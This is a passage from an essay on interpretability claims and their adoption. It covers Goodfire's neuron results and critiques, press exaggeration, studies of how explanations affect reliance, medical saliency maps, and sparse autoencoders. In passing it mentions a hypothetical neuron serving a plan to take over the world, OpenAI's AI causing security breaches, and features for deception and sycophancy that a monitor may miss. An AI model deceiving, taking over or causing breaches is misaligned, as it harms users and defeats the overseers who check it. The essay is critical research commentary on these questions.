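Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. The article's example is a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan for taking over the world when it fires together with one for socks. He also told readers that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted by IBTimes UK. He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

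The objection about completeness matters most to anyone who wants to use the result, because a safety case has to rule out dangerous mechanisms. If the GPT-2 XL sample is representative, about 92,000 of that model's 307,200 neurons don't have one main meaning, and a dangerous mechanism could depend on any of them. Cammarata expects the gaps to shrink because each neuron that researchers explain constrains the explanation of its neighbours, as in a jigsaw puzzle. That is a reason for optimism about the research, but it doesn't assure developers that a model is safe today.

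Goodfire has partly conceded that "one meaning" was loose. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision clarifying that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape. After that revision, Nanda and Cammarata could agree on what makes the neuron fire and disagree only about whether to call it one thing. By then, the press had been carrying the simpler story that the neuron was a V detector all along for more than a week.

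### The companion paper and the outside tests

Goodfire published the technical paper on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90 per cent figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, instead of the whole network.

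Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The model therefore depends mostly on a small set of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. A judge model given the description could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Using the description to predict the strong activations token by token repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

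These are better tests than counting meanings because they could have failed, but they are narrower than they sound. The 95 per cent is for distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text, and a description such as "Colorado" could pass that test even if it couldn't distinguish Colorado from Utah. The 73 per cent applies only when the neuron is firing strongly. Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the essay was. They write in their abstract that "the majority" of neurons have one dominant role, and they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Cammarata is one of the five co-authors, all from Goodfire, so the paper isn't an independent check.

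On 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026), a little-known group on the forum LessWrong, applied Goodfire's test of sparsity to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep to hold the rise in error at 2.9 per cent. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which supports Goodfire's picture. But the number of neurons kept for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so anyone tracing a single prediction in the larger model would have about twenty times as many neurons to examine.

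The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure omits the model's shared expert, which processes every token and whose neurons Goodfire never switched off. If those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent. This was the group's first post on the forum and it had attracted no comments, so its numbers need checking as well.

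Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, found some support for the general idea that neurons are more readable than they seemed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name John both in a prompt about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and in one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same each time. These results can't confirm the 90 per cent figure, because a neuron could add ten unrelated concepts in different contexts and still add only one at a time.

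Nobody outside Goodfire had tested the 90 per cent figure itself by the end of November. inneratom-ai said that they would try next.

### Measured exaggeration in health news

In Cammarata's case, the strongest general statement was in the title he chose, though journalists often get the blame for exaggeration. Research on health news suggests that exaggeration commonly starts before journalists are involved. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal papers behind them and with 668 news stories. About 40 per cent of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did. A third made stronger causal claims, and 36 per cent of releases on animal studies drew inflated conclusions about humans.

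News stories mostly followed the press releases. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it didn't. For conclusions about humans drawn from animal research, the figures were 86 and 10 per cent. Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage. The researchers measured exaggeration against the journal papers, so they didn't count any overstatement in the papers themselves. That could be a serious omission in interpretability, given how often Joshi and colleagues found wording stronger than the method supported.

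Press officers and journalists may each exaggerate the same study independently, so observational research can't show that press releases cause exaggeration in the news. Adams and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine British press offices. They edited some releases to match the strength of the evidence and added explicit caveats to others. Press officers could undo the edits and often did, so the difference between the randomly assigned groups was small. Headlines matched the evidence much more closely when the published release did, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The careful releases got about as much coverage as the others. If the same is true of AI, a laboratory would lose little publicity by announcing its results accurately.

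A small change of wording can overstate an interpretability result, as happened with a paper published in *Science* in February 2026. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted vectors for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. Steering with a vector moved a model's answers towards that concept. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where some of the work took place, announced the method as a way to expose moods and personalities hidden in language models. The steering experiments show that a vector can make a model write as if it were in a certain mood, but not that the model already had that mood. Some of the ambition came from the paper itself, which has "universal" in its title.

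### Money and promises

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability was in a race with the growing power of AI models. He set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years. His forecast was therefore later than his 2027 target, and a reader who remembers only the target date will expect too much.

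Goodfire raised 50 million dollars that same month. Anthropic contributed 1 million, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Amodei had compared AI to a bus that nobody can stop but that people might still steer. Goodfire later replied in *intentional design* that the situation is even worse, because the steering wheel isn't properly connected, and then introduced its work on steering how models train. Goodfire is using the urgency of the problem as part of the case for its product, but that urgency doesn't make the product more likely to work.

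The company's account of the science has also changed. The venture firm Sequoia Capital's page for *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast with Goodfire's chief executive, promotes "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". In a later essay, Cammarata says that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic cases and that networks may not need untangling at all. Researchers should change their minds when the evidence changes, and a company can employ people who disagree, but a customer who had accepted the podcast's description as settled would have had to reconsider once the essay appeared.

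Investors valued Goodfire at 1.25 billion dollars in February 2026, eight months before the essay. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that OpenAI had considered paying at least four times as much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff were investigating why OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The two companies didn't agree on a sale. According to IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run.

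The published essay can't have caused the February valuation or the first talks, because it came out after both. Cammarata's research may still have affected the later talks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in it. Nothing suggests that Ball or roon, both on OpenAI's staff, wrote their praise with a purchase in mind, but people who read their posts in October couldn't have known that OpenAI had been negotiating with the essay's publisher.

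The claim could also affect policy. IBTimes UK suggested that some of the arguments over oversight and regulation weaken if models are more legible than people have said. A preliminary count of neurons in one open model is no better a basis for relaxing the rules than Andreessen Horowitz's claim to the House of Lords was. There is no sign so far that a government has used the count that way.

### Whether anyone acted on it

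On 16 November OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the aim as independent evaluation of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will publish some.

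This is a real use of interpretability at a leading laboratory, and it came a month after the essay, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. It was under pressure over the summer's security breaches, and it said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that several AI companies had signed in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi also links the programme to a promise that Altman made on 12 September, before the essay came out, and argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access he had pledged. Neither the accord nor the promise depends on the claim about how many functions a neuron has.

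So far, the essay is an example of hype that isn't known to have led to adoption. Goodfire's work at OpenAI doesn't look premature either, as long as the other three assessors and OpenAI's usual safeguards stay in place to limit the harm if a method misses something. It would look premature if OpenAI dropped one of those checks because Goodfire's researchers had looked inside a model and found nothing wrong.

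## Why users and organisations adopt explanations before they are tested

Someone who hears that a method reveals how a model works still has to decide whether to rely on it. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on such decisions, mostly using explanations of single predictions rather than probes or sparse autoencoders. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses *over-reliance* to mean accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* to mean rejecting correct advice. To avoid both, a person has to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept advice reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

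### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some versions of each included an irrelevant sentence about the brain. One item was about people who know a fact and overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the irrelevant sentence said that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) reused this item in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*.

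In one study, 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations more highly when those explanations mentioned the brain. Mentioning the brain didn't raise the 48 experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. All three groups still preferred good explanations to bad ones.

Later work has found a weaker effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among the less expert. But in their classroom exercise with 887 students, good explanations scored highest without any neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that brain images added nothing to the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience text. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific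 Explanations*, found that people judged the same neuroscience study sound or unsound depending on whether its result fitted what they already believed.

Terms like "circuits" and "features" could make a claim about an AI model appealing in a similar way, but these experiments didn't test that. They also measured only opinions, and people can like an explanation without acting on it.

### Showing people how a model works

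In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured how people used a model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed numbers and added the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the model's presentation.

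In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely, although most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying them. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the 350,000-dollar figure on the screen corrected the error less than people who couldn't.

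The result held up with 750 new participants and lower prices. Two further experiments pointed to a cause. When participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the formula became better at correcting the model. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the gap between the groups essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail had kept people from noticing the odd combination of rooms. This is fairly encouraging because a line of text fixed the problem, but a designer relying on intuition wouldn't have known the problem existed.

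Most models can also output a confidence score, which takes less effort to produce than an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared explanations with showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. About 100 people per condition judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person.

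On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88 per cent of the time. No type of explanation produced a significant gain on any of the tasks, including explanations written by a human expert.

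The averages combine two opposite effects. When the AI's answer came with an explanation, people did better if the answer was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they did worse if it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there and learned to ignore the AI.

Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent found the AI's help useful when it came with one kind of expert-written explanation, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A company that surveyed its users would probably adopt these explanations, even though measuring the users' decisions would give it no reason to.

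### When explanations help

Some recent experiments do find a benefit from explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom or what to trust, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed photographs and technical specifications. Explanations made their decisions more accurate.

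However, the explanations didn't make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants followed the AI more often in general, and this helped because the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. As a simplified example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and someone who can't tell good advice from bad follows the AI's advice 70 per cent of the time.

- If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, the person is right in 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60 per cent of cases. An explanation that persuades them to follow it 80 per cent of the time raises this to 65.
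- If the AI is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same explanation lowers the person's accuracy from 46 to 44 per cent.

An explanation can pass a trial with a good model and become harmful when distribution shift makes the model worse. A developer who wants to know whether people can catch the model's errors has to include enough of them in the trial and score those cases separately.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change how much people followed the AI. In many real systems, agreement probably is some evidence of accuracy, so their users might be right to give it weight.

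Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used an AI that was right exactly half the time, so participants couldn't do better just by accepting more of its answers. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions, who were given science and mathematics problems they mostly couldn't solve, taken from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its reasoning trace (the text a model writes before it answers), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides.

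| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The last column follows from the paper's accuracy figures, given that half the answers were wrong. The full trace and the two-sided arguments led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4 per cent, against 53.8 with no explanation. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, false trust was highest, at 47 per cent, when people saw no explanation, although they write that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. The one-sided argument increased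 acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the differences in that column could be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are worth testing in a larger trial, though Bansal and colleagues tested something similar and found no significant gain.

The effect of an explanation also depends on its audience. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations misled people without AI experience into trusting a wrong suggestion in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group in 59 per cent of cases. A company can't assume that a format its engineers handle well is safe for its customers.

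Many people don't seem to read explanations closely, though doing so might protect them from misplaced trust. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's written reasoning and found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's verdict. People may be more critical when they can see a contradiction. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted, although conflicting verdicts on used cars had no such effect.

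Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. Until a new kind of explanation is tested, it is sensible to start by assuming that it won't improve performance either.

### Data scientists and their tools

A company might expect more of its own technical staff than of crowd workers, who have little at stake and no training. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools. The first plots what each input contributes in a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to display directly. The second, SHAP, divides the credit for a complex model's prediction among its inputs.

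The researchers had planted common faults in census data on people's incomes. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. Predicted income then jumped at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six planted or built-in problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the plot showed it clearly. Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

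Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and showed about half of them false plots that labelled the least important inputs as the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the other respondents did, so they hadn't ignored the plots. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all respondents rated its readiness above neutral, and some said they would use the plots to persuade a customer.

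The study had no group working without a tool, so it can't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. Some problems were easy to spot, and 10 of the 11 data scientists doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today. The choice of tool also mattered, since survey respondents read the simpler model's plots more accurately than SHAP's. But although every participant had a tutorial, few could correctly describe what the plots showed. Organisations may therefore need to test their technical staff as well as the tool before treating staff approval as evidence that the tool works.

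### Pressures on organisations

One reason organisations adopt methods early is that it is hard to find out which ones are good. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Just over half had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47 per cent because it was popular. Only 29 per cent cited rigorous research. Almost a quarter either hadn't checked whether the explanations matched the model's behaviour or had assumed they did, and 44 per cent said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem.

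The research literature gives buyers little help in judging explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77 per cent as proposing a new method, but only 11 per cent as formally defining what an explanation should achieve and 11 per cent as including a study with users. The model agreed with human readers on 88 per cent of a small sample, so these figures are approximate. Barez and colleagues also describe the field's standards as still evolving. Without an agreed test, careful buyers have no scores to compare and may reasonably choose what other companies use. If many buyers do this, a method's popularity is weak evidence that any of them tested it.

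The law sometimes requires organisations to explain decisions before anyone has settled how to produce good explanations. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects someone. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require lenders to notify applicants they turn down, usually within 30 days. This adverse-action notice must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

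Neither law prescribes an interpretability method. A bank could often describe an AI system's role in a decision without analysing its internals, and a lender could use a model simple enough to read. But a lender that prefers a complex model can easily fill in the notice by running an attribution tool such as SHAP and reporting the inputs with the highest scores. Such methods often conflict on the same prediction, as Mishra and colleagues note, so the notice may name a factor that made little difference. The lender then meets the deadline without knowing whether the notice is as accurate as the law requires.

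Legal pressure may be a weaker reason for adopting explanations than people often suppose. Only three of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents (8.8 per cent) named compliance as a goal. The sample was small and included many researchers, though, and compliance staff at a bank might answer differently.

Competition makes waiting more expensive for a company than for its customers. A firm that tests first may lose sales to a rival that doesn't, although the public loses little if the rival's product is just as good. The firm may also bear only part of the harm if the method fails. In the earlier example of a steering vector that replaces a safeguard, testing first was worth 49 and acting at once only 12. Suppose the chance of success is still 0.6 and the test still costs 5, but the firm bears only a quarter of the harm of 120 and would lose 40 per cent of the benefit of 100 by waiting. For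 the firm, acting at once is then worth 60 − 12 = 48 and testing first 36 − 5 = 31. Even without hype, managers who understand the risks can still skip a test that everyone else would want.

A company also has to persuade customers, investors and regulators that its product is safe, and a labelled picture of a model's reasoning is easier to present than a table of error rates. The evidence that companies choose methods for this reason is mostly indirect. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8 per cent of respondents named increasing trust as a goal, the same share as named finding patterns in data. A persuasive explanation increases trust whether or not it is accurate, so a company that measures success by asking users how much they trust the product won't find out if the explanation is wrong.

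### Saliency maps in medical imaging

Heatmaps on medical images are a well-studied example. They became common in chest X-ray research from about 2017, when researchers used them to show which areas had influenced the predictions of CheXNet, their widely publicised network for detecting pneumonia. The heatmaps looked like something a radiologist might draw, and producing them required no change to the network.

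Many of these maps come from Grad-CAM. The layers near the output of an image network produce a set of small grids, and each grid records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For each value in a grid, Grad-CAM measures how much the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would change if that value rose slightly. It averages these measurements to get a weight for the grid. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the X-ray.

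Suppose two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 in the two grids gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and shows up as hot. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes zero. If the image is 224 pixels wide and the grid has 7 columns, each cell covers a 32-pixel square, so the map is too coarse to outline a small lesion precisely.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A map that explains what the network learned should change when those weights are randomised. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives much sharper pictures, stayed nearly the same until the randomisation had reached the lowest layers. These maps mostly traced the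 edges of objects in the image, so they looked convincing whatever the network had learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, and some methods still produced plausible maps.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues ran four tests on eight saliency methods, using chest X-rays. They applied the weight test and checked whether the maps found the abnormality, whether two training runs of the same network gave similar maps, and whether different networks did. Every method failed at least one test. On images of collapsed lungs, five of the eight failed the weight test. The best map scored 0.224 for locating the abnormality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a network trained to outline it scored 0.404.

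Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located abnormalities less accurately than the radiologists, and the gap was largest for small or irregularly shaped ones. Such a comparison can't determine whether a poorly placed map misreports what the network used or correctly shows that the network relied on something outside the abnormality.

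In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that even a well-placed heat map doesn't show which of the many things in a highlighted region of an X-ray mattered to the network's output. A doctor who sees heat over an inflamed part of the lung will tend to assume that the network detected the inflammation, because that is what the doctor would have noticed. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended deciding whether to trust a system with patients by thoroughly validating its performance, rather than by relying on explanations of single decisions.

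Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect on clinicians in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases included predictions from a standard AI model, and others included predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For the biased model, these highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which could have helped them notice the error.

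Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. That improvement of about 2 points with heatmaps is not statistically significant (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 of benefit). Unlike some explanations in the laboratory studies, these heatmaps didn't make decisions noticeably worse, but a hospital that relied on them to guard against a biased model would have had little protection. The clinicians worked from written cases and might have done better with a real patient to examine.

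By then, heatmaps had reached hospitals. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product for chest X-rays, displayed one over suspicious areas. In 2021, van Leeuwen and colleagues reviewed 100 radiology AI products on sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. They assessed the products as a whole, not their heatmaps, and it isn't clear how many products used saliency maps in the strict sense, then or now. Some heatmaps may come from networks trained on outlined lesions, like those that outperformed saliency maps in Arun's comparison. The criticisms above don't apply to these heatmaps in the same way.

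These results are several years old and concern methods from the 2010s. Research has since partly shifted to other methods. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, 18 per cent dealt with feature attributions such as saliency maps, 19 per cent with mechanistic interpretability and 31 per cent with concepts, including sparse autoencoders. Practitioners have shifted less, and 70.6 per cent of those surveyed had used feature attribution. Clinicians also still want something they can examine. According to research that Mishra and colleagues cite, they accept an AI's findings on an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they can weigh the findings themselves.

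### Debugging and contesting decisions

Defenders of explanations can accept most of these results and still argue that explanations have purposes besides improving users' decisions. Ghassemi and colleagues themselves thought explanations could help developers and auditors find faults. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites evidence that people who understand how a model behaves are better at debugging it. Bansal and colleagues mention a case in which medical experts looked at a readable model and suspected that it had learned a false pattern. The best-known example is a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. Those patients had survived more often, but only because hospitals treated them more intensively.

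A weaker explanation can be good enough for debugging because the developer can check what it suggests. If a heatmap highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray, the developer can cover the label and see whether the prediction changes, and loses only an afternoon if the lead is false. But developers can still miss faults that the tool doesn't reveal, or explain away faults they do see, as one of Kaur's data scientists did with the jump at 38. About three-quarters of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed said that explanations had helped at least moderately. This is some evidence of a benefit, but it is self-reported, and self-reports in Bansal's experiment favoured explanations even though accuracy hadn't improved.

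Contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision about them, is a separate benefit. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her over a missed payment can show that she made it, even if giving reasons never improves the lender's decisions on average. None of the experiments on reliance is evidence against this use, but it needs an accurate explanation even more than debugging does, because the applicant can't check the reason against the model. If the notice cites her card balance when the decision depended on her postcode, she may spend a year paying off the card and be refused again. A lender can test for this before sending notices by changing the stated factor in past applications and measuring how often the model's decision changes.

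## Sparse autoencoders from laboratory result to product

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) went from research to product faster than heatmaps did. Anthropic published its first detailed SAE results in October 2023, on a one-layer language model. By the end of 2024, Goodfire was offering customers the SAE features of a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of the most important comparisons with simpler methods came out only in the following months, and SAEs did poorly in most of them.

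### Training an SAE

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the list of activations for one token, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which the first half of the SAE calculates from x. The second half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get x̂. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. The loss has no term for concepts or for what the model later does with its activations.

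For example, the earlier three-number model has activations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35 for a sentence about a cat in a kitchen. An SAE can reconstruct them exactly with the cat direction (0.8, 0, 0.35) at strength 1 and the kitchen direction (0, 1, 0) at strength 0.5. The cat direction has a length of 0.87, so if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.87 + 0.5) = 0.137. A single direction for cats in kitchens, (0.8, 0.5, 0.35), reconstructs the activations just as well with a penalty of 0.101. If such sentences are common and the SAE has a spare feature, training will tend to produce the combined feature, even if the model handles cats and kitchens separately.

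The combined feature also makes the cat feature less reliable. Switching on both would add to the penalty, so the cat feature may stay off whenever the cat is in a kitchen. Researchers call this *absorption*. A monitor that reads the cat feature would miss those cats, and someone who looked only at the passages that activate the feature wouldn't notice the omission.

The penalty also lowers feature strengths. If the correct answer is one feature of length 1 at strength 1, the loss at strength f is (1 − f)² + λf. The loss is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.95 when λ is 0.1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists this "shrinkage" among the method's limitations, and later designs reduce it, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using the penalty.

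Barez and colleagues list absorption as a known problem with SAEs, along with duplicate features, dead features that never activate, and features that change when researchers repeat the training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starts shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

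### The first results, in 2023

Two groups published the method for language models within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came out in September. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described a more detailed study at Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They chose a one-layer model with 512 neurons because it took little compute to study, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features.

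One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This second result matters more to anyone who wants to use the feature. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns only from activations, so its features could in theory reflect patterns in the text that have no role in how the model works. Neither an accurate reconstruction nor a label based on the passages that activate a feature can rule this out.

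To label features on a larger scale, the researchers had Claude write and test explanations, much as GPT-4 did in the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL's neurons. In a separate test, Claude used the explanations to guess which tokens each feature made the model more likely to produce. It was right 74 per cent of the time for SAE features and 58 per cent for neurons, against 50 per cent for random guessing. One of the researchers rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented, and the median feature scored 12, well above the 8 that the team considered quite interpretable.

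The features also accounted for much of what the layer did. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions only 21 per cent as much as removing the activations. But the researchers warned that explaining the rest could require many more features, and that they had found no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working.

The researchers had also tried the method on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of the copy's features responded to a single word, such as "file", and they couldn't make much sense of the rest. They concluded that the trained model had learned a richer structure. The control was sensible, but it relied on people looking through the features, and later studies showed that automated scores could miss the difference between a trained model and a randomized one.

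### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024. It applied SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model customers were then using. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Templeton and colleagues reported features for sycophancy, deception and insecure code, but cautioned readers against drawing conclusions from the mere existence of these features. For example, a model needs to represent lying to understand a novel in which someone lies.

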